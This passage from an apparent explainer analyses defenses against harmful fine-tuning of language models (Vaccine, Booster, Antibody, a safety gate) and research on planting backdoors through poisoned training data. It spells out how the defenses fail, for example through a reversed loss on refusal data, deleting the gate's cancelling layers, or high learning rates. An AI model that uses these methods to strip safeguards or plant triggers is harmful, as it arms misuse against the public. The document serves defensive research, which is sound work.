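$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of the gradients from all layers joined into one vector. If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, the combined length would be 5. With ρ at 2, the disturbances would have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, so the layer where a disturbance does more damage gets the larger one.

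Each training step therefore goes through the model twice, once to compute the disturbance and once to train with it in place. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37. The provider has to prepare the model only once, since it can reuse the result for every later customer. The direction of the disturbance also matters. When Huang and colleagues used random noise instead, one setting left 56 percent of answers harmful and reduced accuracy on the customer's task to 73.8 percent, compared with 49 percent harmful and 93.6 percent accuracy for a calculated disturbance.

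In the main test, the customer's task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with 1,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | *Vaccine* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 |

Both models were already quite harmful when the customer's data was clean, so the attack did not cause most of these answers. With *Vaccine*, making 5 percent of the data harmful added only 0.4 points to that baseline. At 20 percent, the harmful data added 14.2 points with *Vaccine* and 11.4 with ordinary safety training. Huang and colleagues reply that a provider's ordinary screening would more easily detect a dataset with that much harmful material. This is a fair answer for a closed API, and it shows how much *Vaccine* relies on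 another stage that the provider controls.

Huang and colleagues also tried combining *Vaccine* with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes during fine-tuning to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. In a test with school mathematics problems, weaker penalties made almost no difference to harmful answers or accuracy. The strongest penalty reduced harmful answers from 69.4 to 42.8 percent, but it also reduced accuracy from 20.2 to 6.2 percent, which would leave customers little reason to pay for fine-tuning.

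### Booster: making harmful examples less effective

Booster, a later method also led by Huang, simulates the attack on the weights instead of the representations. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as reducing how far the harmful loss can fall during fine-tuning. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ for the loss on refusals and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ for the loss on harmful answers, the objective is roughly

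$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The second term in the brackets is the harmful loss after one simulated attack step of length ρ, so the brackets contain the amount by which the step reduces that loss. A step that lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.2 gives a penalty of 0.8 times λ, while one that lowers it only to 2.9 gives a penalty of 0.1 times λ. The developer therefore ends up with weights around which the harmful loss is nearly flat, as with the plateau term in BECON.

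Harmful examples then change the weights very little at first. But these small changes add up over hundreds of steps, and Booster does nothing to counter them once the customer's job has begun.

### Antibody: changing how the model learns

Antibody starts from nearly the same flatness penalty as Booster. The main difference is that Antibody recalculates λ at every step, while Booster keeps it fixed. In Antibody, λ is zero if training on refusals is already flattening the surface fast enough. Otherwise, it is just large enough to make up the difference.

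The second part of the method acts during the customer's job. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every example in a batch the same influence on the weights. Antibody uses the model's own safety training to decide which examples deserve less. For each example, with request $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, the provider computes a score

$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the customer's answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)$ is the probability that it gives to a standard refusal. A model with working safety training finds a refusal more likely when the request is harmful, so harmful examples get low scores. The provider then turns the scores of the B examples in a batch into weights

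$$w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

and multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in score affect the weights.

A batch from the law firm might contain three contract summaries, each with a score of 2, and one harmful example with a score of −2. With τ at 1, each summary gets a weight of 33 percent and the harmful example gets 0.6 percent, compared with 25 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. As the model learns the firm's task, it assigns the summaries higher probability, which widens the gap.

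This is closer to an immune response than any of the release-time methods. The model uses what it learned earlier to recognize a harmful example, and the training process then weakens that example's effect.

However, recognition depends on the model's refusals, which the attack is trying to remove. If training weakened them until the harmful example scored 1, the example's weight would rise to 11 percent and the damage would speed up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add another term to the safety training. They shift the model's weights by one simulated attack step and train the model so that it would still refuse after that step.

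The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so the method shifts influence between examples without reducing the total. It therefore needs harmless examples to shift influence to. Nguyen and colleagues tested datasets with up to 25 percent harmful examples. The provider would have to reject entirely harmful datasets at the screening stage.

### How well the three methods work

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using customer data that was one-fifth harmful. They included Lisa, a 2024 method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on the provider's safety examples, and limits how far the weights can move. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for four customer tasks and the average accuracy on those tasks.

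| Method | When it acts | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics | General instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Before fine-tuning | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 62.6 |
| *Vaccine* | Before fine-tuning | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Booster | Before fine-tuning | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
| Lisa | During fine-tuning | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 61.0 |
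| Antibody | Before and during | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 63.5 |

Antibody did far better than the other methods on the first three tasks and didn't lower the customer's accuracy on average. On general instructions, however, nearly a quarter of its answers were harmful and Lisa did better, so Nguyen and colleagues overstate the result when they call Antibody the only method of those tested that defends successfully while still learning the customer's tasks. They ran the general-instruction task only once, and with five times as many epochs as the other tasks, so that figure is less certain.

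*Vaccine* did worse than ordinary safety training on three of the four tasks, although Huang and colleagues had found it better on all four. The larger share of harmful data may be part of the reason, since *Vaccine*'s advantage shrank in Huang and colleagues' results as that share rose. Nguyen and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing better.

Changing the share of harmful data made little difference to Antibody. On school mathematics, raising it from 5 to 25 percent increased harmful answers from 1.8 to 13.5 percent with Booster, but only from 1.1 to 1.3 percent with Antibody. Antibody also kept harmful answers below 1 percent on two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. But the harmful examples for the defense, the attack and the final test all came from versions of BeaverTails. The results therefore show generalization within one domain, and are little evidence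 of how Antibody would perform against a customer whose data contains a different kind of harm.

It also held up well under longer training, with harmful answers below 10 percent after 100 epochs. It was less resistant to higher learning rates, and harmful answers began to increase sharply at 0.0001, ten times the rate in the main tests. A provider that lets customers choose any learning rate could therefore lose much of the protection, but setting a limit could preserve it.

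### What an attacker would take away by running the training

Nguyen and colleagues added the parts of Antibody one at a time, which gives an idea of how much of its protection depends on the provider. On school mathematics, ordinary safety training left 23.9 percent of answers harmful. Adding the flatness penalty reduced this to 13.0 percent, weighting the examples reduced it to 4.4 percent, and extra training on refusals, meant to keep the weighting accurate, reduced it to 1.2 percent. About half of the improvement came from the last two parts.

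If the developer published an Antibody model, an attacker would train it without the weights $w_i$. The flatness would remain, because it is a property of the released model. So an attacker would start from something like 13 percent, and could change the learning rate, the number of epochs and the mixture of data. The effect of the extra training on refusals would also remain, but there would be no weighting for it to support.

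*Vaccine* and Booster would keep their full designs, since the provider finishes both before the first customer arrives, but they would lose the provider's limits on training. Those limits can matter a great deal because the tuned version of Booster that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood only a short attack with little harmful data, and a provider could restrict customers to jobs of that kind.

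Someone who wants a harmful model and controls its training won't run Lisa on their own data or repair the model afterwards, so methods that act during or after fine-tuning offer no protection. A provider can use these methods, but they add computation to every job, which Huang and colleagues considered impractical for some earlier methods.

### Control does not guarantee success

The vaccine comparison can fit a closed fine-tuning API well even when the defense fails, just as a person with a working immune system can still fall ill. The best-known example is OpenAI's early service. When the company opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said that training data would pass through its Moderation API and a GPT-4-based system, CIO Dive reported. Later that year, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*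 that they had broken the model's safeguards through the API with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The attack worked even though OpenAI controlled every stage in the table above. This 2023 result doesn't show how a current service would perform.

Qi and colleagues also found that harmless data can weaken safeguards. Huang and colleagues saw little sign of this in the clean datasets they tried. If it does happen, providers can't prevent it by screening data alone, because there would be no harmful examples to reject.

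*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies et al., 2025) proves limits on defenses that judge each training example or each output alone. A provider can also restrict the settings, test the finished model as a whole, and review everything a customer has done over time. It is unclear how many commercial providers do all of this, or whether any uses a method like Antibody.

### After a failure

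Suppose the law firm's version of Heron passes every test, and a month later the developer notices the model answering questions about poisons. The developer can switch it off that day and suspend the account. It can also search the uploaded data for the cause, correct the screening and retest other customers' models for the same problem. A publisher of open weights could apply what it learned from the same failure only to its next model.

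The developer can't take back the answers the model gave during that month, and someone may have used them to train another model. The developer would also lose most of its control if it let customers download the fine-tuned weights, because each customer would then have an open-weight model.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it is retiring, shows that it routinely withdraws models. Fine-tuned versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were scheduled for removal on October 23, 2026. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. These routine removals show only that the company can remove fine-tuned models, not how quickly it would notice a dangerous one. Removals also affect honest customers. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*,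 a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on training a model would be wasted.

Being able to see failed attempts also helps the provider, whereas attackers with open weights fail in private. Suppose that each attempt through an API has an independent 1 percent chance of working, and that the provider catches and bans the attacker after 5 percent of failed attempts. The chance that they ever succeed is

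$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.05}\approx 0.17$$

or about 17 percent. A provider that detects only one failure in 20 would therefore stop about five out of six such attackers, so long as they couldn't return under another name. Detection doesn't have to be very good to be useful when every attempt is a risk for the attacker.

### OpenAI is leaving the market

The closed fine-tuning API, the setting that best suits the vaccine comparison, is becoming less common, at least at OpenAI. By April 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's API, according to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning and closed it to organizations that had never used it. On July 2, it stopped new jobs for those that hadn't used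 a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs as of January 6, 2027.

OpenAI said it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer developers needed it, not for safety. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting them is cheaper and faster. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." Some customers guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money or free up processors. The company gave neither reason, but it may have had reasons it didn't state.

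Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which will be soon for many customers. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on January 14, 2027, along with all models fine-tuned from them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day can use the result for about eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity.

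Sawers reported that other companies still offered managed fine-tuning as of May 2026, including Google for its Gemini models through Vertex AI and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. He doesn't say which versions of these models customers could train, or how either company screens the data. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* documents a similar service, but the models it lists are several years old, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft sells now. Other services, including the one described in Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, let customers write the training loop themselves, which gives them much more control than a closed API does.

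## Which other settings leave the defender in control?

A closed fine-tuning API is one of several settings where an attacker controls part of what happens to a model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access. Some can access the training data, some the weights, and some only the interface of a fine-tuning service. Others publish a doctored adapter, a small set of extra weights that people download and add to their own models.

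The table below shows what control the defender keeps in each of the same settings. The vaccine comparison "holds" where the defender can respond to harmful training both while it runs and afterwards. It "holds in part" where the defender can respond at only one of those times, or has to rely on honest users or secure hardware. It "fails" where a determined attacker can prevent the defender from responding.

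| Setting | Who chooses the data | Who chooses the objective and optimizer | Who sets the starting weights | Who holds the result | Can the defender inspect and withdraw it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples in the developer's own training | Developer, except for the planted samples | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes | Holds |
| Closed fine-tuning API | Customer, subject to screening | Provider, with some options for the customer | Provider | Provider | Yes | Holds |
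| Honest fine-tuning of open weights | User | User | User, normally as released | User | No | Holds in part |
| Customer-written training loop, weights stay with the host | Customer | Customer | Host | Host | Yes | Holds in part |
| Customer-written training loop, weights downloadable | Customer | Customer | Customer, from the host's list | Customer | Only until the download | Fails |
| Partly locked release | User | User | Developer for the locked part, user for the rest | User | No | Fails |
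| Weights inside protected hardware | User, within the developer's limits | Developer | Developer | User, in encrypted form | Partly | Holds in part |
| Stolen weights | Thief | Thief | Thief | Thief | No | Fails |
| Open weights, malicious user | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | No | Fails |

### Poisoned samples in the developer's own training

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore plant documents and wait for a developer to train on them. This attack is called data poisoning, and its aim is often to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

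In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to find out how many documents such an attack takes. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

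A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on about 260 billion, so the attacker's share of the training data was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016$$

or 0.00016 percent. Earlier research had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest models, that would have meant planting about 155,000 documents of this length.

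The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Without the trigger, the poisoned model still refused harmful requests, so it would probably pass an ordinary safety test.

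The verdict is still "holds," because the developer controls everything except the planted samples and acts after the attacker has committed to them. The developer can then search the data, probe the trained model, train it further on clean text or throw it away. In one test, at least 1,700 more steps on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. This is limited evidence, since the rate varied with how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that a commercial model goes through.

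Immunization may contribute little during pretraining. Antibody, for example, uses the model's own refusals to identify harmful examples, but a model in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse. A document that ends in gibberish also contains no harmful request for the model to refuse.

### When honest users damage a model by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. In *TamperBench*, an unprotected model had a harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. That is not negligible, though it is less than half the average score after deliberate attacks across all the models.

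The effect varies a lot. Huang, Hu and Liu saw little sign of it when they tested *Vaccine* on clean data, while Li, Liu and colleagues found that harmless examples alone could compromise the safety training of chat models. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* reports that training only a small set of extra weights doesn't rule it out.

This kind of accident falls under what Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime, as opposed to the security regime, which covers deliberate attacks. In the safety regime, nobody is working against the safeguard, and the developer may just want to act responsibly or avoid liability.

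The difference comes down to which number the developer should try to lower. Let P describe how often ordinary users choose each combination of data and settings, and let S be the set of attacks that a malicious user can afford. With h for the harmfulness after training, as before, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}\sim P}\big[h(\mathcal{A}(\theta))\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\mathcal{A}\in S} h(\mathcal{A}(\theta))$$

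The average on the left matters in the safety regime, and the maximum on the right matters in the security regime. Suppose Heron, the made-up model, answers 5 percent of dangerous requests after nine out of ten ordinary fine-tuning jobs and 60 percent after the tenth. The average is 10.5 percent, and a developer who makes bad jobs like the tenth half as common lowers it to about 7.8 percent. An attacker who knows how to reproduce a bad job can still get the model to answer 60 percent of dangerous requests.

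SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues' own method, is an awkward fit for the safety regime because it also blocks the harmless training that honest users want to do. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* takes a more selective approach. Its method, SAGE, first estimates the directions in a model's internal representations that carry refusal, and then allows only changes at right angles to them. With a single refusal direction r of length 1, a proposed change Δ to a representation becomes

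$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\Delta\cdot r)\,r$$

If a change has a component of 3 along the refusal direction and 4 along another, SAGE keeps only the 4.

A malicious user would leave this step out, but an honest user has good reason to include it. Honest users can also retest the model's refusals after training and go back to the released weights if something has gone wrong. They then play the role that the immune system plays in a vaccinated person. The comparison holds only in part, because the developer can't see whether users do any of this, and many probably don't.

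### Services where the customer writes the training loop

Thinking Machines Lab runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, which became generally available on December 12, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains that the customer writes a short program on a laptop to specify the data, the loss function and the optimizer settings, and Tinker's servers do the heavy computing. One command calculates the gradients, another updates the weights, and others draw sample answers or save the model's state for later use.

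Other companies offer similar control. Fireworks AI tells customers in *Loss Functions* that they can supply "any differentiable objective," and in an example in its documentation, the customer sets the learning rate.

Data screening is less effective when customers can choose their own training objective. Suppose a customer uploads 500 dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal. This looks like safety data, and a filter that searches for harmful answers would find none. But if the customer's loss function reverses the usual sign, training makes each refusal less likely. To notice this, the host has to examine the data and the objective together. A provider that offers only ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem.

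The host keeps some control. Every batch of data passes through its servers, and it decides which models to offer. Tinker also allows only LoRA, so customers can't retrain all the original weights there. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (last updated January 2026) gives the company the right "but not the obligation" to monitor what customers do, and allows it to suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules or posing a security risk to others. The terms don't specify how much monitoring takes place.

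Whether the defender stays in control depends on what happens to the trained model. Thinking Machines Lab lets customers of its training service, Tinker, download the weights they have trained, and its terms allow them to store and extract open models along with their own changes. Customers who have done this no longer need the service, and suspending their accounts doesn't affect their copies. If the model was already public, an attacker could also have downloaded it and trained it elsewhere. Using Tinker means they don't have to run their own hardware, but it doesn't give them access to anything new. The comparison therefore fails for these models, although a host that monitors its customers may catch careless ones.

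The same terms exclude the company's own models from download unless it agrees otherwise in writing, but allow for customers to fine-tune them. A customer fine-tuning such a model could choose a harmful objective and an extreme learning rate, but the result would stay on the host's servers, where the host could test it before letting anyone use it, monitor the requests and delete it. The comparison holds in part, because the host would have lost most of its influence over the training but would still control what happens afterwards.

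Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* forbids customers to train, fine-tune or download the company's models. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (July 2026) covers weights that the company does make available, including modified versions, and prohibits users from disabling or removing protective measures in order to produce forbidden content. This rule doesn't stop anyone from training the protective measures away, but it gives the company a legal claim against someone who does so for that purpose, provided that it finds out who they are.

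### Releases with a locked component

A developer might also publish a model in which most weights can be trained but a small protective part stays fixed. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a part, the Unidirectional Safety Gate. It lets information pass forward through the model as usual, but when someone trains the model on a harmful example, it stops the gradient from reaching the earlier layers, so those layers learn nothing from the example.

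To build the gate, the developer runs about 100 harmful examples through the model and records their representations, written h. The developer then finds directions in which these representations have almost no component. A fixed matrix W keeps only the part of a representation that lies along those directions, and the gate computes

$$r(h)=\frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

This ratio is close to zero for the examples used to build the gate, tends to be small for similar harmful examples, and is usually larger for harmless ones. If the ratio is at or below a threshold τ, the gate sets the gradient to zero.

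The gate consists of two layers. A "cubic layer" multiplies each representation by a number that is tiny for harmful examples, and an "inverse adapter" restores the original so that the model's outputs don't change. In one dimension, with w as a small constant, the layers are

$$y = w h^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h = (y/w)^{1/3}$$

The cubic layer has slope $3wh^2$. With w = 0.0001 and h = 1, this is 0.0003, so a gradient that passes back through the layer almost disappears. But the gradient also passes back through the inverse adapter, which has slope $1/(3wh^2)$, or about 3,333. The two slopes multiply to exactly 1, so a training program that differentiates through both layers recovers the full gradient.

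The blocking in the experiments therefore has to come from the explicit threshold rule. Huang, Zeng and colleagues describe this rule as a practical approximation to the ideal design, needed partly because small leftover gradients can grow as they pass back through the model. But the rule is an instruction in the training program, so someone who downloads the model and writes their own program can leave it out.

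In tests of the gate, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a defense complied with 74 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples from JailbreakBench, up from 1 percent before. With the gate, the rate stayed at 1 percent, and it didn't change in the other five combinations of model and dataset either. These results were close to guaranteed because the developer had built or calibrated the gate with the attacker's own examples, and the attack trained only the last five layers before the gate. If the gate blocks every example, those layers never change.

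The gate also blocks some harmless training. On BeaverTails, the hardest of the three datasets, it stopped the gradients of 21 percent of harmless examples for one model and 31 percent for the other. It also covers only a limited range of harm. As the developer adds harmful examples, fewer directions remain in which all of them are small, and the exact construction ran out of such directions after 13 to 91 examples. An approximate version handled about 200 harmful examples before it began to block harmless ones.

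Raising the learning rate could defeat the gate without removing it. With the threshold fixed, after further training at a learning rate of 0.00001, the gate blocked all harmful examples and let through 78 percent of harmless ones. At 0.00004, it still blocked all harmful examples but let through only 59 percent of harmless ones. At 0.0003, it blocked nothing. An appendix describes the training data in this test as harmless but unfamiliar, while the main text mentions a small share of harmful examples, so it is unclear whether an honest user could break the gate by accident.

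These results all assume that attackers leave the lock intact. Huang, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is hard to believe for the version they tested, because the two layers cancel out. Deleting both restores the original model, which produces the same answers and trains normally.

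They suggest enforcing the lock by freezing, encryption or fusion, and made a first attempt at fusion. The developer trains a single block to replace both the inverse adapter and the model's next layer, so that deleting the cubic layer alone would break the model. They present this as a feasibility check, and in their main tests the gate comes after the model's last Transformer layer, so there is no next Transformer layer to fuse it with. Fusion might deter someone with little skill. But when the whole model is in a file on the attacker's computer, the attacker can edit the locked part as easily as the rest, so the comparison fails.

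### Weights inside protected hardware

Encryption could enforce a lock if the user's computer never revealed the decrypted weights to its owner. Some processors are designed for this, and a release that uses them might work as follows:

1. The developer gives the customer an encrypted copy of the weights.
2. The customer's processor starts a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read.
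3. The processor signs a statement that identifies the program, a step called remote attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the statement and sends the decryption key only if the program is on an approved list.

The developer then decides what anyone can do with the weights. If the developer approves only a program that answers requests, nobody can fine-tune the model. If the developer also approves a training program with a fixed optimizer, a cap on the learning rate and a filter for harmful data, the arrangement resembles a closed fine-tuning API running in the customer's own building. The training program could also include Antibody's weighting of examples. The developer can withdraw the model by refusing to send the key the next time the program starts.

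Inspection is harder than with an API. Many customers would want this arrangement to keep their data private, so the developer might see only what the approved program reports. The protection also depends on the processor, which is in the customer's possession. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors before, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself. A single successful extraction of the weights would permanently remove their protection, and whoever managed it could publish them.

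For AI models, this is still mostly a proposal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that methods for building safeguards into a model's runtime environment are emerging. Gomes lists two hardware measures against people who fine-tune away a model's safeguards, both from work by Petrie and others. Processors would keep attested logs of training runs, and they would limit the computing power available to programs without attestation. Because these measures apply to processors regardless of the model, they could in principle cover people who train open weights too. But the limit on computing power would have to be very low to stop an attack that takes 34 processor-hours, and a limit that low would affect a great deal of harmless work.

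### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can do. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans stay on its servers. Only safeguards inside the weights go with the stolen copy, and the thief can attack them in private.

Immunization could be more useful against theft than in an open release. An attacker who wants to misuse an open model can usually find a comparable one, which limits how much extra money or work a defense can require. A stolen model may be better than anything available for download, since Epoch AI found the best open models several months behind the best closed ones. Breaking its defense could then be the thief's only way to get those abilities, so the thief couldn't avoid the extra expense and work by switching to another model.

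A group that can break into an AI company's servers and steal a model probably has the skill and money to defeat any defense tested so far. If the thief keeps the model secret, fewer people can misuse it, but the developer may not learn of the theft until much later. If the thief publishes the weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama model, the result is the same as an open release, except that the developer never judged the model safe enough to publish.

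### Control of training or possession of the weights?

Two of the settings separate control of training from possession of the weights. In the first, a customer writes the training loop, but the weights stay with the host. An attacker can then control most of the training, while the defender can still test the resulting model and shut it down. In the second, a closed API runs the training itself, with all its safeguards, and then lets the customer download the model. The provider controls that training completely, but the customer can later train the model again without any of the safeguards.

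Possession of the weights matters more than control of training, because anyone who holds the weights can control later training if they have a powerful enough computer, while controlling one training run doesn't give a customer the weights. Control of training determines whether the defender can respond while the damage is happening. The defender can do this with a closed API, but not when the customer writes the training loop.

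With protected hardware, the customer has the encrypted file and the machine but can run only the programs that the developer approves. A thief who takes encrypted weights without the key can't use them. Possession therefore has to mean more than having a copy. The attacker must be able to run a program of their own choosing on the weights, in a place the defender can't reach. When they can, the comparison with vaccination fails, as it does for partly locked releases, where the lock is part of the file.

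Honest users of open weights are an exception. They possess the model and control its training, but the comparison with vaccination still partly holds because they don't search for weaknesses, and some will repair the damage they cause. The rule therefore applies to people who want to defeat the safeguard, and a developer who publishes weights has to expect both kinds of user.

Even a provider that keeps the weights and runs all the training cannot block every attack. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites work by Kaunismaa and others suggesting that a safeguarded model's answers can help bring out harmful capabilities in another model. An attacker could collect acceptable answers through an ordinary account and train an open model on them. The provider can limit or ban accounts that collect answers in bulk, but it has no control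 over the open model, whose weights the attacker already has.
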